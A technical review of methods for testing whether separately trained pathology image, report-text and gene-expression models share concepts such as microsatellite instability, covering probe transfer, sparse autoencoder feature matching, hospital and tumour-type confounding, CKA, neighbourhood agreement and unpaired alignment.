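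*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes conditions under which a probe transfers exactly between models. If two models represent the same limited set of concepts linearly, each concept corresponds to one linear function on a common space, and a researcher can rewrite a probe from either model for use in the other. Because the theorem assumes that the models share these concepts, it doesn't show that successful transfer implies a shared concept.

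Another reason for caution is that, with a map fitted by ordinary least squares, the test measures only how well a linear function of the slide embedding can predict the text model's MSI score. Because w · Mx equals (Mᵀw) · x, the map turns model B's concept direction w into a direction Mᵀw in model A. With ordinary least squares, this is the same direction the researcher would get by skipping the map and regressing model B's MSI scores on model A's embeddings. The rest of the map has no effect on the result.

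Pathology reports often state the MSI result. When they do, the text model's scores are nearly as good as labels, so a map fitted on "unlabelled" pairs has in effect learned from labels. Successful transfer would then add little to what a direct probe on the slides had already shown.

A stricter version fits M on patients whose reports don't mention MSI, such as people with breast or lung cancer, and tests the transferred probe on colorectal cancers. Success would be much better evidence, because it would mean that MSI has a similar position relative to other features in both models. A failed transfer would be less informative, since the data used to fit M contain little information about how to map MSI.

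Fitting the map also requires many pairs. A matrix that maps a 1,280-number image embedding to a 768-number text embedding has 983,040 entries. When there are fewer patients than numbers in the image embedding, least squares can usually fit the training pairs perfectly and still do badly on new patients. Researchers can penalise large entries in M, or they can first reduce each embedding to its main directions of variation, though this risks losing the concept. In the chest X-ray study, classifiers kept 93.7% of their AUROC with 2,048 pairs and 98.7% with 4,096.

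### Why a flexible map can do the work itself

If M were a deep neural network and the raw pixels of the slide replaced model A, the network could learn to compute MSI from the pixels, given enough pairs, and the transfer would succeed. That would not be evidence that raw pixels share a concept with a language model, because M itself would have computed MSI.

A linear map can do much less, but it can still combine features. If model A has separate features for lymphocytes, mucus and poorly formed glands, M can add them to approximate the text model's MSI score, so MSI can be read from model A even though the model may have no single feature for it.

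Research on model stitching shows that a learned map between two models can be misleading. Stitching joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trainable layer. If the combined network performs well, researchers usually conclude that the two networks have similar representations. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) used connecting layers with very low capacity so that these layers would align the representations without improving the model.

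Even a simple layer connecting two models can do more than align their representations. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) connected small image classifiers and found that accuracy could be high even when the first network's layer came from a much later stage of processing than the layer it fed into. They suspect that the connecting layer had found a representation that differed from the one the second network normally receives but led to similar outputs.

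In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched models trained on other tasks and other kinds of data into image classifiers. They did the same with clustered random noise, which contains no information about images. Stitching can still work in this case because, if each cluster stands for one class, the connecting layer only has to send each cluster to the region that the classifier associates with that class.

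*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares fitting the layer on the final task with fitting it directly on paired representations. Direct fitting is the safer test of similarity because the layer has to reproduce the second model's actual representation, not just any input that gives the right answer. Probe transfer uses direct fitting, so the stitching results are a weaker objection to it than they first appear. The objection still applies in full when the text embeddings contain the MSI result.

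*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out another gap in ordinary stitching, which can make two models that rely on different cues look compatible because it runs only forwards, from one model's representation to the other's output. The paper proposes a check that also works backwards, from a stitched representation to the inputs that could have produced it. For example, recolouring a slide might change one image model's embedding but barely affect another's. A backward test could find this difference, which a forward test on normally stained slides might miss.

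Two simple controls help with any map. One is to fit the map on shuffled pairs, matching each slide with another patient's report, which should reduce transfer to about 50%. The other is to replace model A with something crude, such as an untrained network or the average colour of each tile. If the crude version transfers almost as well, little of the transfer depends on what model A learned in training.

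### Matching sparse autoencoder features

Feature matching doesn't require choosing a concept in advance. The researcher trains a sparse autoencoder on each model, runs the paired samples through both, and records how strongly each feature responds to each pair. A slide has thousands of tiles, so the researcher first has to combine each feature's activations into one value per patient. If they are averaged, a feature that responds strongly to only 1% of the tiles nearly disappears.

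For feature i of model A, the maximum pairwise Pearson correlation is its correlation with the best-matching feature of model B:

ρᵢ = maxⱼ corr(aᵢ, bⱼ)

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the activations of the two features across all the pairs. The average of ρᵢ over model A's features gives a score for the whole model. Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025), in *Explaining How Visual, Textual and Multimodal Encoders Share Concepts*, argue that features which respond often and strongly should count for more, so they use a weighted average:

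weighted score = Σ Sᵢρᵢ / Σ Sᵢ

The weight Sᵢ is the sum of feature i's activations over the dataset. Both versions depend on direction. If every feature of model A has a good match in model B, but B also has many features of its own, the score from A to B will be high and the score from B to A will be low.

Cornet and colleagues compared 21 encoders of ordinary photographs and captions. Some came from models such as CLIP, which consist of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together so that matching images and captions get similar embeddings. Others had learned from images alone or text alone. On 118,287 captioned photographs, the ten larger encoders had these average weighted scores:

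| From → to | All layers | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|
| Image → image | 0.463 | 0.265 |
| Image → text | 0.204 | 0.213 |
| Text → image | 0.168 | 0.173 |
| Text → text | 0.367 | 0.249 |

Comparing only the last layers sharply reduced scores within a modality but left scores between modalities about the same. Cornet and colleagues conclude that most of what image and text models share is in their last layers.

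The most relevant pair is DINOv2, trained only on images, and BERT, trained only on text. Their last layers scored 0.216 from image to text and 0.136 from text to image. The two encoders of SigLIP2, which were trained together, scored only 0.153 and 0.062. The DINOv2 and BERT scores are some evidence that separately trained models can share features. SigLIP2's lower scores also suggest that the measure misses part of what joint training achieves, since joint training aligns whole embeddings without requiring individual features to match.

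These scores need to be compared with a chance level and a realistic maximum. Cornet and colleagues estimated the chance level by shuffling the features across images, which gave a score of 0.0125. Without shuffling, two separate sparse autoencoders for the same image encoder scored 0.585. A score of 0.2 is therefore far above chance, and the realistic maximum is closer to 0.6 than to 1.

The floor would be much higher in a typical medical study. When a feature is compared with N unrelated features on L samples, the highest correlation is roughly √(2 ln N / L). With 8,192 features, this gives about 0.012 for the 118,287 photographs, close to the measured floor. With 500 patients, it gives 0.19, almost as high as the image-to-text scores in the table. Researchers would need to measure the floor by shuffling their own data before they could interpret a score of 0.2.

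The quality of the pairing also matters. The last-layer score from image to text fell to 0.119 with captions collected from the web, which often describe their images poorly. It was 0.133 on a dataset of only flowers, although image models matched one another better there than on general photographs (0.377). Scores may be similarly low in pathology, because it is also a narrow subject and its reports leave out most of what is visible on the slide.

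Cornet and colleagues also looked for individual features of CLIP's image encoder that matched text models better than image-only models. These included features for particular types of vehicle, which can vary widely in appearance. In pathology, researchers could look for features of a slide model that match features of reports but have no good match in other image models. Such features might correspond to a diagnosis whose visible signs vary from case to case.

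Feature matching has several weaknesses when the aim is to find one disease concept. If a dictionary splits lymphocytes into ten features, each may correlate only weakly with a single "lymphocytes" feature in the text model. Many image features can also share the same best match, such as a text feature for colon cancer, which makes the overlap look broader than it is. One-to-one matching avoids this. When matches are weighted by activation, a rare disease feature contributes almost nothing to the total. For MSI, the individual correlations are more useful than the overall score.

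### Two methods for jointly trained models

Two related methods look for shared features inside models such as CLIP, where images and text already have a common embedding space, so one sparse autoencoder can be used for both.

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained sparse autoencoders on four such models. Almost every feature responded mainly to images or mainly to text. To find pairs of features that link the two, they defined the Bridge Score:

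Bᵢⱼ = E[cᵢ(image) × cⱼ(text)] × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

The first factor is the average product of the two activations over matching images and captions, so it is large when feature i tends to be active in an image while feature j is active in its caption. The second is the cosine between the two features' directions in the embedding space. A pair gets a high score only if the features occur together and point in similar directions. Many of the features were nearly perpendicular to the directions that separate images from text, so a feature that responds only to images can still be close in direction to one that responds only to text.

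The cosine would be meaningless for two separately trained models, because their directions belong to different coordinate systems. A researcher could drop that factor, which leaves something close to feature matching, or first fit a map M and use the cosine between Mdᵢ and dⱼ. The second option would bring back the problems of fitting a map.

In the same study, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five sparse autoencoders on one model, changing only the random seed, and compared their 4,096 features. The average similarity between runs was 0.16 across all features, but 0.92 for the 512 most active, which accounted for about 99% of total activation. Feature matching is therefore more trustworthy for common features. Rare but meaningful features, such as one for yaks, tended to change from run to run, and a feature for an uncommon disease could easily do the same.

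Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, start from an assumption about what a shared feature should look like. They call a feature's average squared activation its energy, and assume that a truly shared feature k has equal energy in both modalities:

E[cₖ(image)²] = E[cₖ(text)²]

Equal energy alone doesn't show that a feature carries the same concept in images and text, because the feature could be equally active in both but respond to unrelated examples. The "aligned" sparse autoencoder is therefore trained both to reconstruct the embeddings and to produce similar feature activations for an image and its caption. The reward for similarity has a weight of only about 0.0001.

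Dhimoïla and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data in which they knew the true features. When the shared features were identical in both modalities, the aligned version recovered the activation patterns with an accuracy of 0.52, compared with 0.29 for a standard version. When the shared features differed between modalities, both versions scored about 0.82, which suggests that the reward doesn't create shared features where none exist.

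They then applied it to six image-text models. Reconstruction was about as good as with standard sparse autoencoders, but most features now responded to both images and text. In one version of CLIP, the ratio of these features' contribution to image-caption matching to that of single-modality features rose from 0.33 to 4.2. The ratio also rose in the other five models.

By contrast, Papadimitriou and colleagues found that almost every feature belongs to one modality. Both groups studied CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2. Two dictionaries can reconstruct the same embeddings about equally well but contain different numbers of shared features, so that number depends partly on how the dictionary was trained.

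The equal-energy assumption would also be hard to apply to separately trained medical models. Their embeddings have different scales, so comparing their energies requires choosing a normalisation method. Even then, a shared concept could have unequal energy. For example, a slide might show faint signs of MSI in hundreds of tiles, while the report mentions it once or not at all.

### How a hospital can make two models agree

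In a hypothetical study, two hospitals contribute the same number of patients, and a researcher fits MSI probes in an image model and a text model. In both models, the probe scores average +1 at the first hospital and −1 at the second, perhaps because the hospitals use different stains and report templates. Within each hospital, each model's scores have a variance of 1, and the two models' scores are uncorrelated.

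Across all the patients, each score has a variance of 2, of which 1 comes from differences between patients at the same hospital and 1 from the difference between hospitals. The covariance of the two scores is 0 + 1 = 1, since only the difference between hospitals contributes to it. The pooled correlation is therefore

r = 1 / √(2 × 2) = 0.5

The correlation between the slide and the report is 0 within each hospital. The overall correlation of 0.5 would please many researchers, but it gives no information about which patients have MSI beyond what the hospital's name would give.

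Collecting more patients from the same two hospitals wouldn't help. The pooled correlation would stay at about 0.5 and only become more statistically significant.

### Correcting for the hospital

In **stratified shuffling**, the researcher shuffles the pairs within each hospital, so that each slide is paired with another patient's report from the same hospital, and recalculates the correlation. In the invented study, the shuffled pairs would also give about 0.5, which shows that the correlation doesn't depend on matching each slide to its own patient's report. Shuffling across both hospitals would give about 0, making the real correlation look like evidence of a shared concept when it isn't. If b out of m shuffles give a correlation at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1).

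The same procedure works for the other tests. For probe transfer, the researcher refits M on the shuffled pairs, and any success that remains must come from differences between hospitals. For feature matching, the researcher repeats the search for the best matches after shuffling. Shuffling within groups that share both a hospital and an MSI status is stricter, because any correlation beyond the shuffled level must come from finer agreement between the models.

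**Partial correlation.** This method removes the part of each score that the hospital predicts and correlates what is left. If h is +1 for one hospital and −1 for the other, the formula is

r_AB·h = (r_AB − r_Ah r_Bh) / √((1 − r_Ah²)(1 − r_Bh²))

In the example, each score has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with the hospital. The numerator is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the partial correlation is 0. With more than two hospitals, the researcher can subtract each hospital's average from its patients' scores, which is equivalent. Both methods remove only differences in the average, so if one hospital's scanner also makes the scores more spread out, some of its effect will remain.

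**Held-out hospitals.** Testing the probes or the map at hospitals that contributed no training data shows whether the result holds with a new stain and scanner, which the other two methods can't show. The researcher has to calculate the correlation separately at each new hospital, because pooling the hospitals could recreate the original problem.

*Criteria for the use of omics-based predictors in clinical trials* makes a similar recommendation for genomic predictors. When samples come from several sites that handle them differently, researchers should show that the predictor works within each site. The paper also warns that if a laboratory processes samples from patients who responded to treatment in one batch and the rest in another, a predictor may learn only to tell the batches apart.

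These corrections can remove real signal. A centre that specialises in inherited cancer will see more MSI than a general hospital, and subtracting each hospital's average removes this true difference along with the effect of the stain. The corrected correlation may then be too low. If all the MSI tumours come from one hospital and all the others from another, no statistical method can separate the effect of the disease from that of the hospital.

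Sample size is another limit. If 500 patients with colorectal cancer are split equally among five hospitals, each hospital has about 15 patients with MSI, and a correlation estimated from 15 patients is very imprecise. Combining the within-hospital estimates helps, but a study of this size could still miss moderate agreement.

### Hospital signals in pathology models

Pathology models encode which hospital a tissue sample came from. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises two large evaluations. De Jong and colleagues tested ten models and could predict the medical centre from the embeddings of nine of them with 93% to 99% accuracy. Many classifier errors occurred because tissue from the same centre had similar embeddings. Kömen and colleagues gave 20 models robustness scores between 0.463 and 0.877, and none was fully robust.

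The Robustness Index behind such scores measures whether an embedding's nearest neighbours tend to share its biology or its medical centre. The current benchmark, PathoROB, covers 28 biological classes from 34 centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a different measure and ranks 20 models in nearly the same order on three benchmarks, with a correlation of about 0.90. Hospital dependence therefore seems to be a fairly stable property of a model, so the choice of image model affects how serious the problem is.

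*Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) notes that the source institution can still dominate the geometry of the embeddings after the colours of the slides are standardised.

An embedding could encode which centre a slide came from without a classifier using that information. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested whether classifiers use it, with six frozen models and four sets of skin, breast and lung slides, each from two centres. They kept the number of training slides fixed and varied how strongly diagnosis was associated with centre, from no association to the strongest possible. In the test slides, diagnosis and centre were always unrelated, so a classifier that relied on the centre would lose accuracy. As the association in the training slides grew stronger, accuracy fell across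 models and datasets.

Some models were much more robust than others. Averaged over the whole range of associations and all four datasets, balanced accuracy (where guessing gives 50%) was 85.0% for CONCH but 67.3% for Kaiko. The embeddings of CONCH and KEEP, the two models trained with text as well as images, also grouped slides by centre less than those of the other models. But training with text doesn't reliably make a model robust. With the same method of combining tiles, KEEP scored 54.8% on one of the breast cancer datasets, the lowest of all six models.

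Carretero and colleagues also tried ComBat, a standard method that estimates and removes each centre's effect on the average and spread of the embeddings. It lowered the score in 34 of 48 settings, and the average change across all 48 was a drop of 0.63 percentage points. ComBat may have removed information about the diagnosis along with the effects of the centre. When comparing two models, it seems safer to leave the embeddings unchanged and correct the final scores, where the researcher can at least see what the correction does.

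Similar effects occur outside pathology. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues examined how much 18 image models agreed about the nearest neighbours of each chest X-ray. The dataset an image came from explained 48% of the variation in agreement, while the medical findings explained 10%. A linear classifier could also identify the scanner's manufacturer from the embeddings 86% of the time, compared with 32% for always choosing the most common one.

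Most of this evidence concerns images. A hospital can create false agreement between a slide and a report only if the text model also encodes the hospital. This is likely wherever hospitals use their own templates and abbreviations. Gene expression data also have batch effects. Before comparing two models, a researcher can test for this by fitting a probe for the hospital to each one.

### Tumour type and the 437-patient study

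Tumour type can have the same effect as the hospital. In *Pan-Cancer Prediction of Genomic Alterations from H&E Whole-Slide Images*, Ma, Nishikubo and colleagues (2026) used pathology foundation models to predict mutations in 437 patients with 26 kinds of cancer. All the patients came from one hospital in Osaka and their slides went through one type of scanner, so differences between hospitals can't explain the results.

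The AUROC was 91.6% for mutations in APC, a gene often damaged early in colorectal cancer. But 78.4% of the patients with an APC mutation had colorectal cancer, and within that cancer the AUROC was 71.4%.

Ma and colleagues conclude that tumour type had inflated the overall result. The drop alone is weak evidence for this, because the test set contained only 21 colorectal cancers. The 95% confidence interval ran from 39.7% to 100%, which includes both chance performance and the original 91.6%.

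By a rough calculation, recognising the tumour type would be enough to explain most of the 91.6% AUROC. A predictor that only recognised colorectal cancer would flag 78.4% of the patients with APC mutations. Only 67 of the 437 patients had colorectal cancer, so it would wrongly flag at most about 15% of the patients without the mutation. The AUROC of such a yes-or-no predictor is (1 + 0.784 − false alarm rate)/2, which is between 82% and 89%.

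Probes on two models could easily agree because both models encode tumour type. A report normally names the tumour type, a slide shows it, and gene expression reflects the tissue that the tumour came from. In a study that mixes many cancers, probes for APC mutations in all three kinds of model would correlate strongly even if none of them could detect the mutations. MSI is also concentrated in a few cancers, so researchers need to test for it within one tumour type at a time.

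A probe trained to detect one molecular marker may partly detect other tumour features that tend to occur with it. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues found strong dependencies between molecular markers and other features of the tumour across several cancers and datasets. The accuracy of a predictor for one marker varied considerably with the status of the others. For example, colorectal tumours with MSI are more likely to have a BRAF mutation and to grow on the right side of the colon, so a probe trained to detect MSI may partly detect either of these.

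However, researchers shouldn't correct for everything correlated with MSI. Removing the influence of the stain and the report template makes the comparison fairer because neither has anything to do with the disease. But MSI helps to attract lymphocytes, so removing their influence would remove part of what the two models may share. A better approach is to look at tumours that have many lymphocytes but no MSI. Stomach cancers linked to the Epstein-Barr virus are useful here because they often contain many lymphocytes but rarely have MSI. If both models give these tumours high MSI scores, the models probably share a concept of lymphocytes.

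## Comparing the whole geometry of two models

The tests described so far each cover one concept at a time. Researchers can also compare how two models arrange all the samples, using relations between samples such as which patients lie close together. This requires paired samples but not labels or a map between the models.

### Neighbourhood agreement and CKA

**Neighbourhood agreement** is the share of a sample's nearest neighbours that two models have in common. For each of n patients, the researcher finds the k patients with the most similar slide embeddings and the k patients with the most similar report embeddings. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are these two sets for patient i, then

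agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

The score is 1 if every patient has the same neighbours in both models, and 0 if no patient has any neighbour in common.

**Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** uses the similarities themselves. The researcher subtracts each model's average embedding, then fills a table K with the inner product of every two patients' embeddings, Kᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ. CKA measures how closely the two models' tables match:

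CKA = Σ (K_A)ᵢⱼ (K_B)ᵢⱼ / √(Σ (K_A)ᵢⱼ² × Σ (K_B)ᵢⱼ²)

Each sum runs over all pairs of patients. CKA lies between 0 and 1, and rotating one model's embeddings or multiplying them all by a constant doesn't change it.

Suppose two models each represent six patients by a single number. In this simple case, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two rows.

| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
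| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

In both models, patients 1 and 2 are nearest neighbours, as are 3 and 4, and 5 and 6. With k = 1, neighbourhood agreement is therefore 1, the maximum. CKA is only 0.25 because the models put the three pairs in different orders.

Conversely, CKA can be high when nearest-neighbour agreement is low. Suppose model A places four patients at 0, 1, 3 and 4, and model B swaps the middle two. Another four patients, 100 units away, follow the same pattern. No patient has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so agreement is 0, but CKA is 0.999 because the large gap between the two groups dominates the score.

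Neighbourhood agreement ignores distances and everything beyond the k nearest neighbours, while CKA can miss differences along directions that account for little variation. CKA can also fall when the order of all distances is the same in both models. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the example of one model stretching long distances more than short ones, which leaves every point's nearest neighbours unchanged.

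### Why a shared concept can leave both scores low

Suppose two models each vary equally along 100 independent directions and share only one of them, which represents microsatellite instability (MSI). With a very large number of patients, their CKA would be 1/100. A linear probe could still find MSI in both models, and the two probes' scores would agree perfectly.

Neighbourhood agreement has a similar problem. Suppose a dataset has 200 colorectal cancers, 30 of them with MSI, and each tumour's ten nearest neighbours in each model are drawn independently at random from the other tumours with the same MSI status. The expected agreement between the models is 10/29 for tumours with MSI and 10/169 for the rest, or 0.10 on average. Two unrelated models would score 0.05. MSI status therefore adds only 0.05 to the score, even though it constrains every neighbour.

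Classifiers transferred well between the chest X-ray models of Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, even though the models had few nearest neighbours in common.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) gives a mathematical model of how this can happen. In it, each sample has a short list of attributes that is the same for every model, but each model assigns its own direction and strength to each attribute. If noise is low and the directions are nearly perpendicular, samples that share many attributes are close together in every model. The larger geometry can still differ because the strengths differ. MSI would be one attribute among many, so two tumours with MSI would be neighbours only if they also shared other attributes.

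The researchers found some support for this idea using sparse autoencoders, whose features often matched better between image and text models than the original embeddings did. They also found that language models and text embedding models matched more closely on common words than on rare ones. Models may likewise match less closely on rare diseases, although the experiment didn't test that.

### Chance agreement and the Platonic hypothesis

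In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, they converge on the same representation of reality, whatever kind of data they learned from. The main evidence came from 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. With k = 10, the better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with image models. With CKA, Huh and colleagues saw only "a very weak trend", as Bangachev and colleagues point out.

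Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two ways in which bigger models can get higher scores without being more alike. One is width, the number of dimensions in the embedding. Between two unrelated models, neighbourhood agreement averages

k / (n − 1)

because each neighbour in one model has that chance of also being a neighbour in the other. For 1,024 samples and k = 10, this is 0.0098, whatever the width. The chance level of CKA, by contrast, rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of samples. Shi and colleagues give its average over shuffled pairs as

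√(D_A × D_B) / (n − 1)

where D is a model's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions along which its embeddings vary substantially. If D is 100 for both models in a study of 500 patients, unrelated models would have an average CKA of 0.20. That is far above the 0.01 that one shared direction in 100 would contribute.

Searching over layers also inflates the score. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 24 and 32 layers give 768 comparisons, and the highest of 768 chance scores will usually be well above their average. Deeper models give more comparisons, so their scores are inflated more.

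Permutation calibration corrects for both effects. The researcher shuffles the pairs many times and recalculates the score each time, then finds the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If s is the real score, then

calibrated score = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

A score no better than chance becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. If the original score came from a search over layers, each shuffle has to repeat the whole search, with the same shuffled order in every layer.

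Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models. After calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbourhood agreement stayed near 0.85. As capability rose, the models agreed more on which samples were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. The researchers therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge only on local neighbourhood relationships. The CKA correlation of 0.45 is weaker evidence of convergence, but it doesn't show that convergence is absent.

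They also warn that the shuffling has to stay within any groups in the data. In a medical study, this means shuffling within each hospital and tumour type, as in the probe tests.

### What counts as a neighbour in a larger collection

A sample's ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 may not be very similar to it, because the collection may contain nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with far more images and captions. With k = 10, agreement between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 for 1,024 samples to 0.008 for 15 million. Agreement between two image models or two language models remained much higher, at 0.35 to 0.62. Agreement between the image and language models stayed stable if k grew with the collection, so that the neighbours were always the nearest 1%.

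A simple example with tumours shows the same pattern. Suppose a collection has 1,000 tumours, 100 of each of ten types, and two models have only their representation of tumour type in common. In each model, a tumour's ten nearest neighbours are a separate random draw from the other 99 tumours of its type, so the expected agreement is 10/99, or 0.10. This is ten times the chance level of 0.01 and would look impressive in a paper. With 100,000 tumours, 10,000 of each type, agreement falls to 0.001. If the number of neighbours, k, also rises from 10 to 1,000, agreement returns to 0.10.

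Real image and text models seem to share more than broad categories. Shi and colleagues enlarged a collection of captioned photographs 64-fold, from 256 to 16,384. With k = 10, median agreement between image and language models fell about 11-fold, from 0.091 to 0.0085, whereas it would fall roughly 64-fold in the tumour example. Agreement between pairs of image models fell only about 2.4-fold, and agreement between language models that differed only in their random seed showed almost no decline.

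Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for a standard set of photographs. Longer captions brought the language models closer to the image models, but the improvement levelled off at 100 to 250 words. CKA between image and language models reached 83% to 92% of its level between two image models, while a stricter score, the rank correlation between the two models' lists of all pairwise distances, reached only 51% to 58%.

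The researchers conclude that image and text models share broad categories but organise the details differently. However, when they compared only photographs of the same class, the stricter score between image and text models was still 77% to 85% of the score between image models, so the two kinds of model must share some of the detail too.

Their study also points to a difficulty with pathology reports. Neighbourhood agreement assumes that each image has one matching text, but many slides could fit the same short, standardised report. Agreement fell when the researchers added more captions for each image or more images for each caption, so a low score may reflect how the images and texts were paired as well as how the models represent them.

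### Does the correction remove too much?

Shi and colleagues argue that calibration may have removed the upward trend in CKA. After a search over layers, the threshold τ mostly depends on the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair with the highest real score. Suppose the best raw CKA rises from 0.40 in a small model to 0.50 in a large one, while the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.30. The calibrated score then falls from 0.33 to 0.29.

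They tested this on four families of language models, each in several sizes. The table gives the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with image models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed, weakened or reversed the trend in the three families where the threshold grew at least as fast as the raw score. When the researchers used a fixed layer instead, either the middle or the last, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that convergence of the whole geometry remains an open question.

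This is a good reason to choose the layer in advance, but the trends are weak evidence for either side. Two of the families have only three sizes, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The results also depend on whether the researchers clip extreme values in the embeddings, as Huh and colleagues did. With clipping, the correlation with size for BLOOMZ at the middle layer was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbourhood agreement. Without it, the correlations were −1.00 and −0.92, so even the trend in neighbourhood agreement, which remained after calibration, can reverse.

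### Neighbourhoods or coarse clusters?

Gröger and colleagues find that only neighbourhoods converge, while Koepke and colleagues find that only coarse structure is shared. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from the word "neighbourhood". Ten nearest neighbours out of 1,024 samples are about 1% of the collection, and Koepke and colleagues also found stable agreement at that level. In a pathology collection of that size, a tumour's ten nearest neighbours might have little in common beyond the tumour type.

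The two studies also measure different things. Gröger and colleagues looked mainly at whether agreement increases as models improve, and CKA could be high for all the models without showing such an increase.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) add that earlier comparisons mixed up two distinctions. Neighbourhood agreement is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and uses them. To separate the two distinctions, they devised a global score that ignores distances. For each model, they linked all the samples into a single network with the smallest possible total length, then counted the links that two models share. After calibration, this score rose with model capability, as neighbourhood agreement did. When they also required the distances to match, the trend weakened for both scores. On this evidence, models converge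 more on which samples belong together than on how far apart they are, both locally and globally.

However, this network always includes the link between each sample and its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links shared between image and language models. The new score therefore mostly measures neighbourhood agreement with k = 1 and gives little information about global structure.

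Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) compared coarse and fine structure more directly in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*. They grouped images and captions into clusters, then measured image-text agreement for the cluster centres and for the members of a single cluster, using the same number of points each time. Agreement was much higher for the centres. For most scores, the ten main directions of variation captured most of the agreement between the full embeddings, though neighbourhood agreement needed about 100 directions.

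This is another reason to study MSI in one tumour type at a time. MSI is one of the larger divisions between colorectal tumours, so a comparison limited to colorectal cancer is more likely to reflect it.

### Aligning two models without pairs

If two models arrange their samples similarly enough, it may be possible to match them without knowing any pairs. A researcher might have slides from one group of patients and gene expression from another, and try to line up the two sets by their shapes alone. Schnaus and colleagues developed a method for this called GeoWarP:

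1. Subtract each model's average embedding and scale every embedding to length 1.
2. Sort each model's samples into 30 clusters and find the one-to-one matching of cluster centres that gives the highest CKA. Repeat this on 30 random subsets and average the results.
3. Use the matched clusters to guess a partner for each individual sample.
4. Find the orthogonal map W that brings the guessed partners as close together as possible.
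5. Use W to guess better partners, then refit W, and repeat 100 times.

The cluster matching is essential because steps 4 and 5 only refine an existing guess and usually fail from a random start. The matching works because each cluster has a recognisable pattern of similarities to the others. For example, a cluster that is close to two others and far from the rest in one model may have a counterpart with the same pattern in the other model.

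An orthogonal map can rotate or reflect the embeddings but can't stretch them, so it preserves distances and angles. It is therefore a stricter test of shared structure than the linear maps used for probe transfer.

To measure success, the researchers use pairs that they withheld from the method. For each mapped sample, they count how many of the other candidates lie closer to it than its true partner does:

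error = average share of candidates closer than the true partner

An error of 0 is perfect, and random matching would give 0.5. GeoWarP's average error over 21 pairs of image and language models was 0.154 on captioned photographs and 0.236 when the images and captions came from different datasets. CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs, had an error of 0.0006. GeoWarP therefore tends to find the right general area but rarely the right caption.

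A few known pairs can improve the result considerably. In one test with up to 20 pairs, GeoWarP's error was 14 to 28 times lower than the best competing method's. Most competing methods needed 100 to 500 pairs to match GeoWarP's result with no pairs. Needing so few pairs could be useful in medicine, where paired data are scarce, but the test used everyday photographs.

### Results for biomedical data

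Schnaus and colleagues also tried GeoWarP on 14 pairs of data types, from brain recordings to galaxies. CKA explained 69% of the variation in error between them (R² = 0.69), so models with a more similar geometry were usually easier to align. These are the main biomedical results:

| Pair | Error | CKA | Neighbourhood agreement (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA and chromatin accessibility, blood cells | 0.089 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
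| RNA and chromatin accessibility, cell lines | 0.209 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| RNA and surface proteins | 0.225 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| Human and mouse RNA | 0.338 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Histology and gene expression, kidney cancer | 0.369 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Cell images and gene expression | 0.483 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Tumour tissue and MRI, glioma | 0.484 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Tumour tissue and CT | 0.487 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

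Chromatin accessibility, the data type in the two best results, records which stretches of a cell's DNA are unpacked and available for use. It is closely related to RNA, and both measurements came from the same cells. For the blood cells, SCOT+, a method designed for such data, had an error of 0.121, and GeoWarP did better. After alignment, a cell's nearest match in the other data type belonged to the right cell type 94.2% of the time.

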